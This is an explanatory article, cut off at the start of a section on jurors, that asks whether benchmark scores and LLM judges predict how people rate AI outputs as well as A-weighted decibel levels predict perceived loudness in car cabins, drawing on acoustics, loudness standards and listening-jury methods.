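# Jury ratings and objective proxies: do benchmark scores for AI outputs predict perceived quality as A-weighting predicts loudness?

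## What are a listening jury, an objective proxy and a benchmark score?

A listening jury is a group of people who rate or compare sounds under set conditions. Vehicle makers use juries, or panels, to learn how passengers will perceive the noise inside a car. Because juries are slow and expensive, engineers do most of their daily work with an objective proxy, a number that software calculates from a recording without listeners. The best known is the A-weighted level, written dB(A), which is the sound level in decibels after a filter has reduced the frequencies that the ear hears less well. Developers of artificial intelligence make a similar choice. They sometimes ask people to judge what a system writes, but more often they run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that gives each system a number.

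Suppose an engineer drives two cars over the same rough road and measures 67 dB(A) in one and 68 dB(A) in the other. Customers may still find the car with the lower reading harsher, because a single level for the whole drive doesn't show whether the noise was a steady hum or a string of knocks, and they may mind knocks much more. Now suppose a software company has to choose between two language models, programs that answer written requests with text. One scored 77 percent on a benchmark and the other 82. The company wants to know whose answers its customers will prefer, but it only knows how many tasks each model got right.

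The standing advice in both fields is to check measurements against people's judgements. SAE International, the professional body for vehicle engineers, publishes a rating scale for tyre noise and ride comfort. It says engineers will continue to need people's ratings to establish what their measurements mean, however good the measurements become. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, similarly advises anyone who scores outputs automatically to validate the scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

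### Noise, vibration and harshness

The engineer works in noise, vibration and harshness (NVH). In SAE International's *Controlling noise, vibration, and harshness* (2003), noise means unwanted sound, vibration is something people typically feel rather than hear, and harshness usually means sudden, short events at higher frequencies. NVH engineers trace these to their sources, such as the engine, tyres, wind or body shell, and then change the structure or the insulation. They have had a lot of success in lowering the overall sound level, with cabin noise falling by an average of 0.3 dB(A) a year between 1980 and 2000, about 6 dB(A) in all. As cars get quieter, though, sources that used to be inaudible become noticeable, and the job shifts from removing sound to balancing it, a task for which a single level measurement is least useful.

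"Harshness" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Sound Quality Aspects of Impact Harshness for Light Trucks and SUVs* (Blommer, Amman and colleagues, 2003) uses it for the sound and vibration inside a vehicle when its tyres hit an expansion joint, a railway crossing or another break in the road. *Recent Advances in Sound Quality* (Van de Ponseele, 2010) uses it for the rasp of a sound whose level rises and falls at a moderate rate. Engineers have a calculated measure of this rasp called roughness, which is a better name for it because a motor can rasp even on a smooth road. With either meaning, people are the final judges. "Harshness is what the customer feels," Carla Bailo, then head of research and development at Nissan North America, told WardsAuto, adding that many of the company's targets were purely subjective.

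### What a benchmark counts

A language model's output can be a one-word answer, an essay, a legal argument or a working computer program, so no single scoring rule suits everything. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the stored one. The main kinds of automatic score are these:

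- Exact answers. If the stored answer to a GSM8K problem is 42, a model that finishes with 42 gets the point and a model that finishes with 41 gets nothing, however sensible its working.
- Software tests. Where the task is to write a program that sorts lists, the grader runs the program on lists whose correct order it already holds, and passes it if they all come back in order.
- Overlap with a reference. The grader compares the output with something a person wrote. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had a model argue human-rights cases, and counted how far the paragraphs of fact that it cited were the ones that the court had cited.
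- Learned metrics. Developers train a model on people's past choices between answers, and it then gives new answers a number. The best of these in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a test on creative and other subjective writing, picked the preferred text in 81.8 percent of English pairs.
- LLM judges. A general-purpose language model receives grading instructions and marks or compares the outputs. On the same writing test fourteen such judges averaged 53.9 percent, where tossing a coin gives 50.

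Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3 percent used exact matching at least in part, while 17.1 percent used LLM judges and 13.0 percent used human ratings. Only 1.8 percent relied on human ratings alone. The share using LLM judges has probably grown since, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now says that LLMs often do automatic grading. A good reason for the shift is that people can express one idea in many ways, and a program that compares text character by character cannot recognise them all as the same answer. The network's guidance also points out that evaluators who keep to whatever is easy to score drift towards measuring abilities a machine can mark and away from the ones they cared about.

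### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same number each time it is applied to the same thing, and valid if that number reflects what it is meant to reflect. A sound level meter that reads 67 dB(A) on every pass over the same road is reliable, but that consistency doesn't make 67 dB(A) a valid measure of harshness. The term "construct validity" comes from psychology, where researchers had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts. "Mathematical reasoning" is also a construct that nobody can observe directly.

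An LLM judge can be reliable without being valid. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts when shown the same items again (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but both also favoured answers in a particular position. Because every pair was shown in both orders, each position should have won half the time, but Qwen's favoured position won about 69 percent of the time. Repeating the test would not have exposed this bias, because the judge repeats it too. Several other judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, had almost no such bias, so each judge has to be checked for it separately.

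Benchmark accuracy can also lack validity in a more obvious way. Raina and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 three sets of instructions for forecasting European Court of Human Rights rulings on freedom of expression. Three senior law students rated how fully the model worked through each step of the legal reasoning, from 1 to 5.

| Instructions to the model | Correct forecasts | Students' rating of the reasoning |
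|---|---|---|
| No guidance on legal method | 82% | 3.95 |
| An expert's step-by-step method | 77% | 4.45 |
| The court's own guide to the article | 77% | 4.22 |

The instructions that produced the best forecasts also produced the reasoning that the students rated lowest, and the two that tied on forecasts got different ratings. The exact figures deserve limited weight. With only 22 cases, 82 percent and 77 percent are one case apart, and individual ratings varied by far more than the gap between 4.45 and 4.22. A more serious problem is that a program answering "violation" every time would also have scored 77 percent, without any reasoning. The accuracy figure may still be useful to someone interested in forecasts, but it is a very poor measure of legal reasoning.

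### Correlation and R²

To find out how well a proxy tracks a panel, researchers usually calculate a correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two sets of numbers rise together along a perfect straight line, at −1 one falls steadily as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Take five invented cars, with a panel rating out of ten for how pleasant each one sounds:

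| Car | Level, dB(A) | Panel rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 8 |
| B | 67 | 6 |
| C | 68 | 7 |
| D | 69 | 5 |
| E | 70 | 4 |

The average level is 68 and the average rating is 6. Each car's level and rating differ from these averages, and the products of the two differences add up to −9. The squared differences add up to 10 for the levels and 10 for the ratings. Then r = −9 / √(10 × 10) = −0.9, which is negative because the ratings fall as the level rises. Squaring r gives R² = 0.81, so a straight line through the data accounts for 81 percent of the variation in the ratings.

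That correlation is strong, but it would still mislead the engineer from the opening example, where cars B and C measure 67 and 68 dB(A) and the panel prefers the louder one. A measure can have a high r across a whole range of cars and still rank two cars with close readings in the wrong order.

Real figures for cars are similar. In *Subjective Response to the Noise Inside Cars*, a study from around 1979 at Britain's Motor Industry Research Association, Callow played listeners pairs of recordings from five cars and asked which they preferred. Averaged over four experiments, preference correlated with dB(A) at −0.87, an R² of about 76 percent. Zwicker loudness, a more elaborate calculation that imitates the ear, reached −0.92, or 85 percent.

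The remaining quarter could be experimental error, with listeners judging only by level, or it could reflect something they heard that dB(A) leaves out. Callow tested this by adjusting one set of recordings to the same dB(A) and playing them again. If only level mattered, the listeners should have chosen at random, but they were about as consistent as before and agreed with one another about as well. Callow then combined these equal-level preferences with the ordinary dB(A) figures, and the correlation with the original preferences went from −0.90 to −0.98 in one experiment and from −0.87 to −0.99 in another. The combined figure is no use as a proxy, since it takes a panel to produce it. But the stronger correlation makes it hard to believe that the gap was experimental error, and shows that listeners could hear most of what dB(A) missed.

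A good correlation is also evidence only for the conditions that produced it. Griffin (2007) warns in *Discomfort from feeling vehicle vibration* that people who call a method of predicting discomfort "validated" usually have limited evidence from one specific situation, and none for the full range of conditions in which others will apply it.

### Loudness, quality and correctness

Whether a number matches what people think depends on what they were asked. They might report the strength of a sensation, such as how loud a sound is, or judge quality, such as how pleasant it is or which of two sounds they would rather live with. AI outputs can also be correct or incorrect, and people may not perceive that at all.

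Loudness and quality are sometimes closely related. In a study at Renault, *Road Noise Subjective Assessment in Cars* (Parizet, Deumler and Milland, 1996), thirteen listeners compared recordings of eight cars on a rough road. Judged loudness correlated with dB(A) at 0.9 and with Zwicker's measure at 0.95, and annoyance correlated with judged loudness at 0.96. Parizet and colleagues suggest that dB(A) did so well because the sounds had rather similar frequency content. But for six of the thirteen listeners, four of them from the company's NVH department, annoyance depended less closely on loudness.

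With less uniform sounds, the two can disagree. Genuit (1996), in *Objective Evaluation of Acoustic Quality Based on a Relative Approach*, describes two alternative control devices, each with an electric motor, in the same car. The one that sounded better measured 1.8 dB(A) higher and was 1.4 sones louder. A sone is a unit of perceived loudness, and doubling the number of sones means a sound is heard as twice as loud. The other device was quieter but unpleasant because its sound was pulsing and modulated. Genuit reports no panel figures for the comparison, so it is better taken as an illustration than as a test, but it does show that someone choosing the quieter part could pick the worse-sounding one, even with a perfect loudness meter.

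Correctness has no real counterpart in the car, because a passenger can't be mistaken about finding a ride harsh, while a reader can be delighted with a false answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of language-model answers took density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. People do notice correctness to some extent. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators made 96 comparisons between pairs of answers and saw no difference in 39. In the other 57, their preference matched an automatic correctness score 41 times, or 72 percent. An LLM judge produced that score, so some of the mismatches may be the judge's errors rather than the annotators'.

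Which proxy looks good also depends on what it is meant to predict. Norman and colleagues tested the same 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the reference labels are experts' preferences between answers, and on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A low correlation between a correctness benchmark and a preference panel could therefore mean that the benchmark is poor, that the panel rewards fluent mistakes, or that each measures a different thing well.

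### The standard that A-weighting sets

The central question is whether benchmark scores predict how good people find AI outputs as well as A-weighted levels predict how loud people find sounds. The comparison is a little unfair to the benchmarks, because loudness is a sensation, while quality is a judgement that draws on more than one property of the output.

However, A-weighting is itself a limited predictor. Flindell, Rice and colleagues (1990), in *Jury Trials of Individual Road Vehicle Pass-by Noise*, point out that the filter does not match the ear at the higher levels of road traffic noise, where hearing is much more even across frequencies. Van de Ponseele finds that A-weighted level correlates well with perceived quality only across wide ranges of products. It can distinguish a van from a limousine, but an engineer choosing between two limousines needs a better measure. A company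 choosing between two language models whose benchmark scores differ by five points may well need a better measure than those scores.

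## How does A-weighting reduce a sound to one number, and when does that number mispredict loudness?

A-weighting started from people's judgements of loudness. In the early 1930s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted to use physical measurements to calculate how loud a noise would seem, and found that intensity alone was a poor guide. Fletcher and Munson (1933), in *Loudness, Its Definition, Measurement and Calculation*, give the example of a flute and a bass drum placed so that they sound equally loud, even though the drum's sound reaches the ear with many times the intensity of the flute's. A single number for loudness therefore has to discount low frequencies, but it is hard to know by how much.

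### Equal-loudness contours

Fletcher and Munson had listeners compare a pure tone of a given frequency with a reference tone at 1,000 Hz (1 kHz), and noted the levels at which the two seemed equally loud. Listeners heard the tones through telephone receivers worn on the ears, which the researchers calibrated against tones in open air. Because people differ, the researchers averaged the results of several observers with normal hearing to represent a "typical listener". They called the level of the matching reference tone the sound's loudness level. Its unit is now the phon, so a sound that seems as loud as a 1 kHz tone at 40 dB has a loudness level of 40 phon.

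An equal-loudness contour is a line through all the tones that share one loudness level. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the current set in *Acoustics — Normal equal-loudness-level contours* (2023). The contours represent the average judgement of people aged 18 to 25 with normal hearing, who face the source, use both ears and hear no reflections from walls. ISO confines the contours to pure tones because it has too little data on other sounds, and cautions that they may be less valid for broad bands of noise. Car passengers usually hear broad bands of noise in a small space full of reflections.

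The formula behind the contours gives the sound pressure level L that a tone needs in order to reach a loudness level P in phon. Sottek, Lobato and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the ISO 226:2023 Equal-Loudness-Level Contours by Standardized Loudness Methods*, set it out in a form equivalent to this:

L = (10/α) × log₁₀{ (4 × 10⁻¹⁰)^(0.3 − α) × [10^(0.03P) − 10^0.072] + 10^(α(T + U)/10) } − U

T is the faintest level people can hear at that frequency, U describes how well the ear transmits that frequency, and α sets how fast loudness grows with level. At 1 kHz, where α is 0.3 and U is 0, the other terms cancel and L equals P, as the definition of the phon requires. At 100 Hz, α is 0.433, U is −8.2 dB and T is 26.5 dB, so a tone needs 78.5 dB to reach 60 phon. The larger α matters most for A-weighting because it makes the loudness of a low tone grow faster with level.

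### From a contour to a filter

To make a filter out of a contour, engineers turn it upside down. If a low tone needs 20 dB more than a 1 kHz tone to sound equally loud, the meter takes 20 dB off it. The designers of A-weighting used Fletcher and Munson's 40-phon contour, which describes fairly quiet sounds. They also needed a curve that simple electrical circuits could produce, so the filter is a smooth approximation to the contour. Cross-Spectrum, an acoustics website, gives the formula, and Acoustic Toolbox's *iec 61672 1 2013*, the documentation of a software library, lists the four frequencies that fix its shape:

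R(f) = 12194² f⁴ / [ (f² + 20.6²) (f² + 12194²) √((f² + 107.7²)(f² + 737.9²)) ]

A(f) = 20 log₁₀ R(f) + 2.0 dB

Adding 2.0 dB makes the weighting zero at 1 kHz. At 100 Hz, R is 0.0877, or −21.1 dB, so the weighting is −19.1 dB.

The meter then adds up the weighted energy across all frequencies. Suppose a sound combines a 100 Hz tone at 80 dB with a 1 kHz tone at 60 dB. Weighting reduces the first to 60.9 dB and leaves the second at 60.0 dB, so the total is 10 × log₁₀(10^6.09 + 10^6.00), or 63.5 dB(A). A single 1 kHz tone at 63.5 dB would give the same reading.

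The table sets A-weighting beside the adjustments that follow from ISO's current contours, calculated from the formula above. All figures are in dB.

| Frequency | A-weighting | From 40-phon contour | From 60-phon contour | From 80-phon contour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 Hz | −26.2 | −33.0 | −25.8 | −18.3 |
| 100 Hz | −19.1 | −24.2 | −18.5 | −12.5 |
| 250 Hz | −8.6 | −10.3 | −7.4 | −4.3 |
| 500 Hz | −3.2 | −3.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
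| 1 kHz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 kHz | +1.0 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| 8 kHz | −1.1 | −11.6 | −11.5 | −11.3 |

Below 1 kHz, the filter fits the 60-phon contour much better than the 40-phon contour, although its designers started from a 40-phon curve. Salomons and Janssen found the same with the previous edition of the contours in *Practical Ranges of Loudness Levels of Various Types of Environmental Noise* (2011), and concluded that A-weighting accurately indicates the loudness of low-frequency tones at around 60 dB. At 8 kHz, A-weighting is off by about 10 dB at every level. This error matters more for a hiss than for the noise of passing vehicles, whose A-weighted spectrum peaks around 1 kHz.

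The contours have changed much more than the filter has. Researchers reported significant errors in ISO's earlier contours in 1985, and replacing them took 18 years, according to Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata (2024), in *Revision of ISO 226 "Normal Equal-Loudness-Level Contours"*. Between the 2003 contours and the current ones, the difference is 0.6 dB at most. But the contours that ISO published in 1987 were considerably flatter at low frequencies than the 2003 ones, which made A-weighting seem to badly underrate low-pitched sounds. Salomons and Janssen show that the discrepancy is smaller with the 2003 contours. So part of the case against A-weighting came from errors in the human data used to judge it.

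### Two tones with the same reading

A 1 kHz tone at a sound pressure level of 60 dB and a 100 Hz tone at 79.1 dB both measure 60 dB(A), because the filter takes 19.1 dB off the 100 Hz tone. The 1 kHz tone is at 60 phon by definition, and according to ISO's formula the 100 Hz tone is at 61 phon, so a typical listener would find the two almost equally loud. When both are raised to 80 dB(A), the 1 kHz tone is at 80 phon, but the 100 Hz tone reaches 90 phon.

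| Reading of both tones | 1 kHz tone | 100 Hz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB(A) | 40 phon, 1.0 sone | 33 phon, 0.6 sones |
| 60 dB(A) | 60 phon, 4.0 sones | 61 phon, 4.2 sones |
| 80 dB(A) | 80 phon, 16 sones | 90 phon, 31 sones |

The sone figures come from a conversion in the Zwicker method. They put the 100 Hz tone at nearly twice the loudness of the 1 kHz tone at 80 dB(A), but only a little over half at 40 dB(A). The filter subtracts 19.1 dB at 100 Hz whatever the level, while the ear becomes relatively more sensitive to low frequencies as sounds get louder, so no fixed filter can match the ear at every level. The error is smaller at the levels found in car cabins. At 68 dB(A), a 100 Hz tone is about 4 phon louder than a 1 kHz tone with the same reading.

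### Zwicker's calculation

The ear doesn't simply add up energy across frequencies, and this causes a second error that a better filter would not remove. Fletcher and Munson already accounted for this by writing the loudness of a complex sound as a sum over its components, N = b₁N₁ + b₂N₂ + …, where each N is the loudness a component would have alone and each b is the fraction of that loudness, between 0 and 1, that remains when the other components are present. A faint tone next to a loud one of similar frequency has a b of zero because nobody can hear it.

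The German acoustician Eberhard Zwicker turned the idea into a procedure that is now an international standard. For a steady sound it goes as follows:

1. The software takes the level in each third-octave band (a slice of the spectrum a third of an octave wide) and corrects it for the path through the outer and middle ear.
2. It arranges the slices into critical bands. The inner ear works like a row of filters, each with its own stretch of membrane, and a critical band is the range of frequencies that one filter covers. The bands are about 100 Hz wide below 500 Hz and get wider above that. Zwicker's scale has 24 of them, in units called Bark.
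3. It lets the excitation in each band spill over into its neighbours, mainly the higher ones. Where the spill-over is stronger than the neighbour's own sound, that sound contributes nothing, which is how the method represents masking.
4. It converts the excitation at each point on the scale into specific loudness, the loudness per Bark.
5. It adds up the specific loudness over all 24 Bark to get the total in sones.

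*Research on Fault Prediction Method of Elevator Door System*, which uses the method to detect failing lift doors by their sound, gives the last two steps as

n(z) = 0.08 (E_T/E₀)^0.23 × [ (0.5 + E/(2E_T))^0.23 − 1 ]

N = ∫ n(z) dz, from z = 0 to 24 Bark

Here E is the excitation at position z, E_T is the excitation of a sound just audible in quiet, and E₀ is a fixed reference. If E equals E_T, the square bracket is 1 − 1 and the specific loudness is zero, as it should be at the threshold of hearing. Well above the threshold, ten times the excitation multiplies the specific loudness by only 10^0.23, or about 1.7. A tone's total loudness grows a little faster, because a stronger tone also produces excitation over more of the scale.

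The total in sones and the loudness level in phon are two ways of writing the same result. Above 40 phon the conversion is

N = 2^((P − 40)/10)

so that 40 phon is 1 sone and every further 10 phon doubles the loudness. Below 40 phon loudness falls away faster, and the standard uses a different expression, P = 40 × (N + 0.0005)^0.35.

The doubling rule is a simplification. In *Considerations in modeling the nonlinearity of human hearing for loudness perception*, Becker, Sottek and colleagues (2025) re-examined Zwicker's 1958 listening tests, which asked people when a tone was twice or half as loud. Starting from 40 phon, listeners needed an average increase of 11 dB to hear a doubling. Extending their judgements up the scale gives 9.8 sones for a tone at 80 phon, while the standard gives 16. Becker and colleagues work for HEAD acoustics, and one of them designed the rival method they recommend,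 but the data are Zwicker's own. The correction should make people wary of statements like "twice as loud", though it doesn't affect which of two tones is louder.

### Energy spread over many bands

Because loudness grows slowly within a band, adding energy in new bands makes a sound louder than adding the same energy to a band it already occupies. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. A 1 kHz tone at 60 dB(A) has a loudness of 4 sones. If the same energy is split equally among fifteen bands, the level in each falls by 10 × log₁₀ 15, or 11.8 dB, to 48.2 dB. If each band sounded as loud as a 1 kHz tone at that level, it would contribute 1.77 sones, and the fifteen together would come to 26.5 sones, or 87 phon. The reading would still be 60 dB(A), but the loudness level would be 27 phon higher.

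That figure is an upper bound because it sets all of Fletcher and Munson's fractions to 1, which leaves out masking. Salomons and Janssen did the full calculation, using an American loudness standard that includes masking. At the same dB(A), the calculated loudness level of noise covering fifteen adjacent third-octave bands was 15 to 20 phon higher than that of noise in a single band. The difference was smaller for mostly low-pitched sound, because at low frequencies several third-octave bands fit inside one critical band and the ear merges them.

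Listeners hear the effect too. In Hellman's *Contribution of Tonal Components to the Overall Loudness, Annoyance, and Noisiness* (1985), a study for NASA, eleven people with normal hearing rated the loudness of sounds, including a 1 kHz tone and noise from 100 to 7,000 Hz, using any numbers they thought appropriate. They gave the noise larger numbers than the tone at the same sound pressure level.

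At the same dB(A), real noises differ less in loudness than a pure tone and a wide band of noise do. Salomons and Janssen calculated the loudness of spectra that roughly cover those of traffic, aircraft and industry, and found that the loudness level varied by about 10 phon at the same dB(A), which is a factor of two in loudness by the doubling rule.

### When the reading falls and the loudness rises

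A sound can become louder even as its dB(A) reading falls. Rhona Hellman and Eberhard Zwicker addressed this in a 1987 paper, *Why can a decrease in dB(A) produce an increase in loudness?*, which Acoustics Today (2007) cites in an account of the American loudness standard. A difference in bandwidth is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a machine whines at 1 kHz with a reading of 70 dB(A), which is 70 phon and 8 sones. An engineer removes the whine, but the repair introduces broadband air noise at 66 dB(A). If the noise gains 15 phon from its bandwidth, the lower end of Salomons and Janssen's range, its loudness level is 81 phon and its loudness about 17 sones. The reading has dropped by 4 dB(A), but the machine sounds about twice as loud.

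Hellman's 1985 experiment contains reversals of this kind. Ten listeners judged the loudness of 33 combinations of a 1 kHz tone and broadband noise, each varied separately between about 70 and 100 dB. Their judgements generally rose with the overall level, but with sharp jumps and drops, so that some combinations sounded less loud than others with a lower level. For example, noise at 84 dB with a 74 dB tone has an overall level of 84.4 dB, while noise at 70 dB with an 85 dB tone comes to 85.1 dB. The second sound could still be less loud, because most of its energy is in a single critical band. Hellman plotted the judgements against unweighted level, but with a 1 kHz tone and noise this evenly spread, A-weighting should change the readings by only about a decibel, so many of the reversals would probably remain. Hellman found the same pattern with the other tones tested and in the judgements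 of individual listeners.

A-weighting also mispredicts the loudness of musical notes, though less severely. In *Loudness Assessment of Musical Tones Equalized in A-weighted Level* (2011), listeners heard recorded notes at various pitches from four wind instruments (clarinet, flute, oboe and trumpet), all set to the same dB(A). The notes' loudness still varied systematically with instrument and pitch, in ways the researchers could relate to each note's spectrum. Making the notes equally loud required level adjustments well above the smallest change people can normally notice.

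A Danish experiment, *Laboratory Evaluation of Annoyance of Low Frequency Noise*, makes it possible to put a figure on how well dB(A) does with everyday noises. Eighteen people rated the loudness of eight recordings by marking a line 10 cm long, and each recording was at 20, 27.5 or 35 dB(A). These are their average ratings, from the loudest noise overall to the quietest:

| Noise | 20 dB(A) | 27.5 dB(A) | 35 dB(A) |
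|---|---|---|---|
| Drop forge | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Cooling compressor | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Traffic | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Discotheque | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Fast ferry | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Generator | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Steel factory | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Gas turbine | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

Over all 24 averages, the correlation between dB(A) and rated loudness is 0.92, an R² of 84 percent. It is that high mainly because the levels covered a range of 15 dB. The drop forge at 20 dB(A) was still rated louder than the gas turbine, the ferry and the steel factory at 27.5. At any one level, dB(A) predicts no differences in loudness, yet the average ratings spread over 1.4 to 1.8 points. Each added decibel raised the rating by about 0.2 points on average, so that spread equals a change of 7 to 9 dB(A). With eighteen people, the smaller differences could be chance, and because all of these sounds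 were very quiet, the figures may not carry over to louder ones such as a car at speed.

### Sounds that change over time

The drop forge, a machine that hammers hot metal into shape, sounded loudest in the Danish experiment at every level. A likely reason is that its noise comes in blows, while a dB(A) figure for a whole recording normally averages energy over time. A steady hum at 67 dB(A) for a minute has practically the same average as one second of banging at 85 dB(A) followed by 59 seconds of near silence.

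Yoshida and Chaki (2014) tested how timing affects the perceived loudness of road-traffic noise. They played people samples with almost the same average dB(A) but different proportions of quiet and loud moments. The sample that was quiet most of the time, with its energy in fewer loud moments, seemed the softest, which is the opposite of what the drop forge suggests. Perhaps people judging a long stretch of traffic consider how often it is quiet, while people hearing hammering attend to the blows, but in both cases the average leaves out information they use.

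ISO's *Acoustics — Methods for calculating loudness* (2017), or ISO 532-1, is one of two standards that extend the loudness calculation to changing sounds. It contains Zwicker's method for steady sounds and a second version that works from the recorded signal moment by moment. This version also allows for masking in time, where one sound hides another just before or after it. ISO prefers a time-varying model for most technical sounds because most of them vary.

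The newer standard, ISO 532-3, comes from a different group, Moore, Glasberg and Schlittenlacher. ISO's *Acoustics — Methods for calculating loudness* (2023) describes two outputs. Short-term loudness follows brief events such as a single word or musical note, and long-term loudness follows a whole sentence or phrase. For a sound of up to two or three seconds, the highest long-term value predicts loudness well. The method also accepts different signals at the two ears and covers impacts such as gunshots, so it can handle a tyre hitting an expansion joint. It doesn't give an overall loudness figure for sounds longer than five seconds, so anyone who wants a single number for a ten-minute drive has to decide how to combine the values over time.

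Calculated loudness is itself a proxy, and different methods give different results. Sottek and colleagues tested how well three methods reproduce ISO's current equal-loudness contours between 100 Hz and 10 kHz. The typical error (root mean square) was 5.6 dB for ISO 532-1, 3.0 dB for ISO 532-3 and 1.6 dB for ECMA-418-2, which Sottek designed. ISO 532-1 did worst largely because its makers kept the superseded 1987 contours for continuity. The test used only pure tones, which reveal little of a loudness model's advantage over a filter. Still, an engineer who replaces dB(A) with sones has to name the calculation method, because figures from different methods aren't comparable.

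### Loudness and annoyance

Even a perfect loudness figure would not be enough to predict how much a sound annoys people. Meunier, Van Eeckhoutte and Moore (2021), in *Loudness*, point out that loudness is the main influence on noise annoyance, since in most situations the louder sound is also the more annoying. But other properties matter too, and the presence of a tone in the noise is one of the best documented. Salomons and Janssen cite several studies in which tonal noise annoyed people more than broadband noise at the same level, even though broadband noise is louder at the same level. If an engineer wants to predict annoyance, a loudness model could therefore correct a dB(A) reading in the wrong direction.

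NASA studied this because aircraft cabins combine low tones with the rushing noise of air along the fuselage, called turbulent-boundary-layer noise. In *Effect of low-frequency tones and turbulent-boundary-layer noise on annoyance*, 108 people in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs reflections, rated the annoyance of 240 sounds with tones between 80 and 315 Hz. A-weighted level underpredicted their annoyance by the equivalent of up to 5 dB, meaning that some sounds with tones were as annoying as sounds without tones whose A-weighted level was up to 5 dB higher. Unweighted level overpredicted annoyance.

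Engineers sometimes account for tones by adding a fixed penalty to the reading. In the NASA results, the right penalty depended on the measure and on the shape of the background noise, so a 5 dB penalty that works for dB(A) in one cabin could be wrong in another.

How people understand the question also matters. Hellman's listeners judged loudness, annoyance and noisiness in separate sessions. The instructions tied loudness to the intensity of the sound, and annoyance to the listener's own reaction to noise, for example after a hard day's work. But the pattern of jumps and drops was similar for all three. Hellman took this as a sign of a common basis, which fits the view that annoyance and noisiness depend mostly on loudness. A half-hour laboratory session may also be a poor test of what annoys a tired person at home.

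### What A-weighting is good for

But A-weighting is easy to apply. It needs one filter and one average, and two competent people with standard meters will get the same number from the same sound. The alternatives require a choice between methods, some of which take much longer to compute. Sottek and colleagues found that ISO 532-3 took 22 times as long as ISO 532-1, even in optimised software.

A-weighting's best-known fault, its heavy discount on low frequencies, may also matter less than critics suppose. In listening trials with road-traffic noise, Torija and Flindell (2015) varied the low frequencies separately from the rest. A change in the low frequencies affected listeners as much as an equal change in the middle and high frequencies only when the low-frequency content was at least 30 dB stronger. They concluded that common criticisms of this discount may be relatively unfounded for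 road traffic.

More elaborate measures don't always predict much better than dB(A). Zwicker loudness was only slightly ahead in the car studies by Callow and by Parizet and colleagues. In *Validity of arithmetic average of sound pressure levels in octave bands*, Tachibana, Sonoda and colleagues (1993) tried a plain average of the octave-band decibel levels, which is even simpler than a filter. For broadband sounds, it worked as well as Zwicker's loudness level. The average gives quiet and loud bands equal weight, so it rises when energy spreads across bands, which may be why it did so well. Salomons and Janssen present evidence that loudness varies at equal dB(A), but they do not recommend replacing dB(A) for environmental noise. They think that A-weighted levels with suitable corrections may be just as good.

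A-weighting is most reliable for comparing sounds with similar spectra. If two cars produce the same mixture of frequencies and one measures 3 dB(A) higher, both readings are wrong by nearly the same amount, so the car with the higher reading is louder. The same applies to measurements of one car before and after its carpet is thickened, provided the carpet reduces every frequency by about the same amount. The comparison fails if a modification removes a hum but adds a hiss, because the spectrum has changed. A-weighting also doesn't help much when listeners are responding to something other than loudness, as they seem to have been in a 2024 road-noise study where level explained little of the jury's ratings.

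## How is a panel of people turned into a measurement?

When listeners respond to something other than loudness, engineers have to ask them what they prefer, and the answers depend on how they ask the question. In *Guidelines for Jury Evaluations of Automotive Sounds*, published by SAE International, Otto, Amman and colleagues (1999) offer many rules of thumb that had worked well in their own projects and invite other engineers to point out gaps. Later guides from universities and companies that sell jury software also offer practical advice of this kind. They agree on most of the procedure, but some of their numbers, such as the maximum session length, seem to be based more on experience than on experiments.

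### Recording and playback

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know which of six cars has the most pleasant road noise. Jurors could ride in all six, but no two drives sound quite the same, and people compare sounds less reliably after a long gap. For these reasons, the University of Salford's *Jury testing*, a guide based on tests of household appliances, recommends playing recordings to jurors.

Engineers usually record with a dummy head, a model of a human head with a microphone in each ear canal. The recording captures how a listener's head, outer ears and torso alter the sound, and over headphones it feels like sitting in the car. Salford's researchers got fairly similar results for appliances with one ordinary microphone, but they warn that this might not hold for a car, where sound arrives from every direction. *Sound Quality Jury Testing*, a guide from the software maker Siemens, advises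 recording with an ordinary microphone as well, because researchers developed most sound metrics on that kind of recording. The jury then hears the dummy-head recording, and the software calculates the metrics from the other one.

The engineer then calibrates the playback by placing a device on the microphone that produces a tone at a known level, say 94 dB, and recording it. If the tone comes back through the headphones at 91 dB, the engineer raises the playback by 3 dB. The recording settings have to stay the same for every car, or the loudest could play back as the quietest. Headphones also need a correction because they reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others. Eaton and Civille, in *Lexicon for Product Sound Quality*, still prefer headphones to loudspeakers because everyone hears the same thing whatever the room. *Hörversuche durchführen* (2022), a guide by the German instrument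 maker HEAD acoustics, suggests adding a subwoofer where deep bass matters, as it can with road noise.

A recording can be technically perfect but made in the wrong place. The Salford team recorded kettles in a kitchen and in a room with absorbent walls, and people's opinions of the kettles were quite different between the two. Recording a car involves a similar choice of road, speed and seat.

### Jurors, order and fatigue

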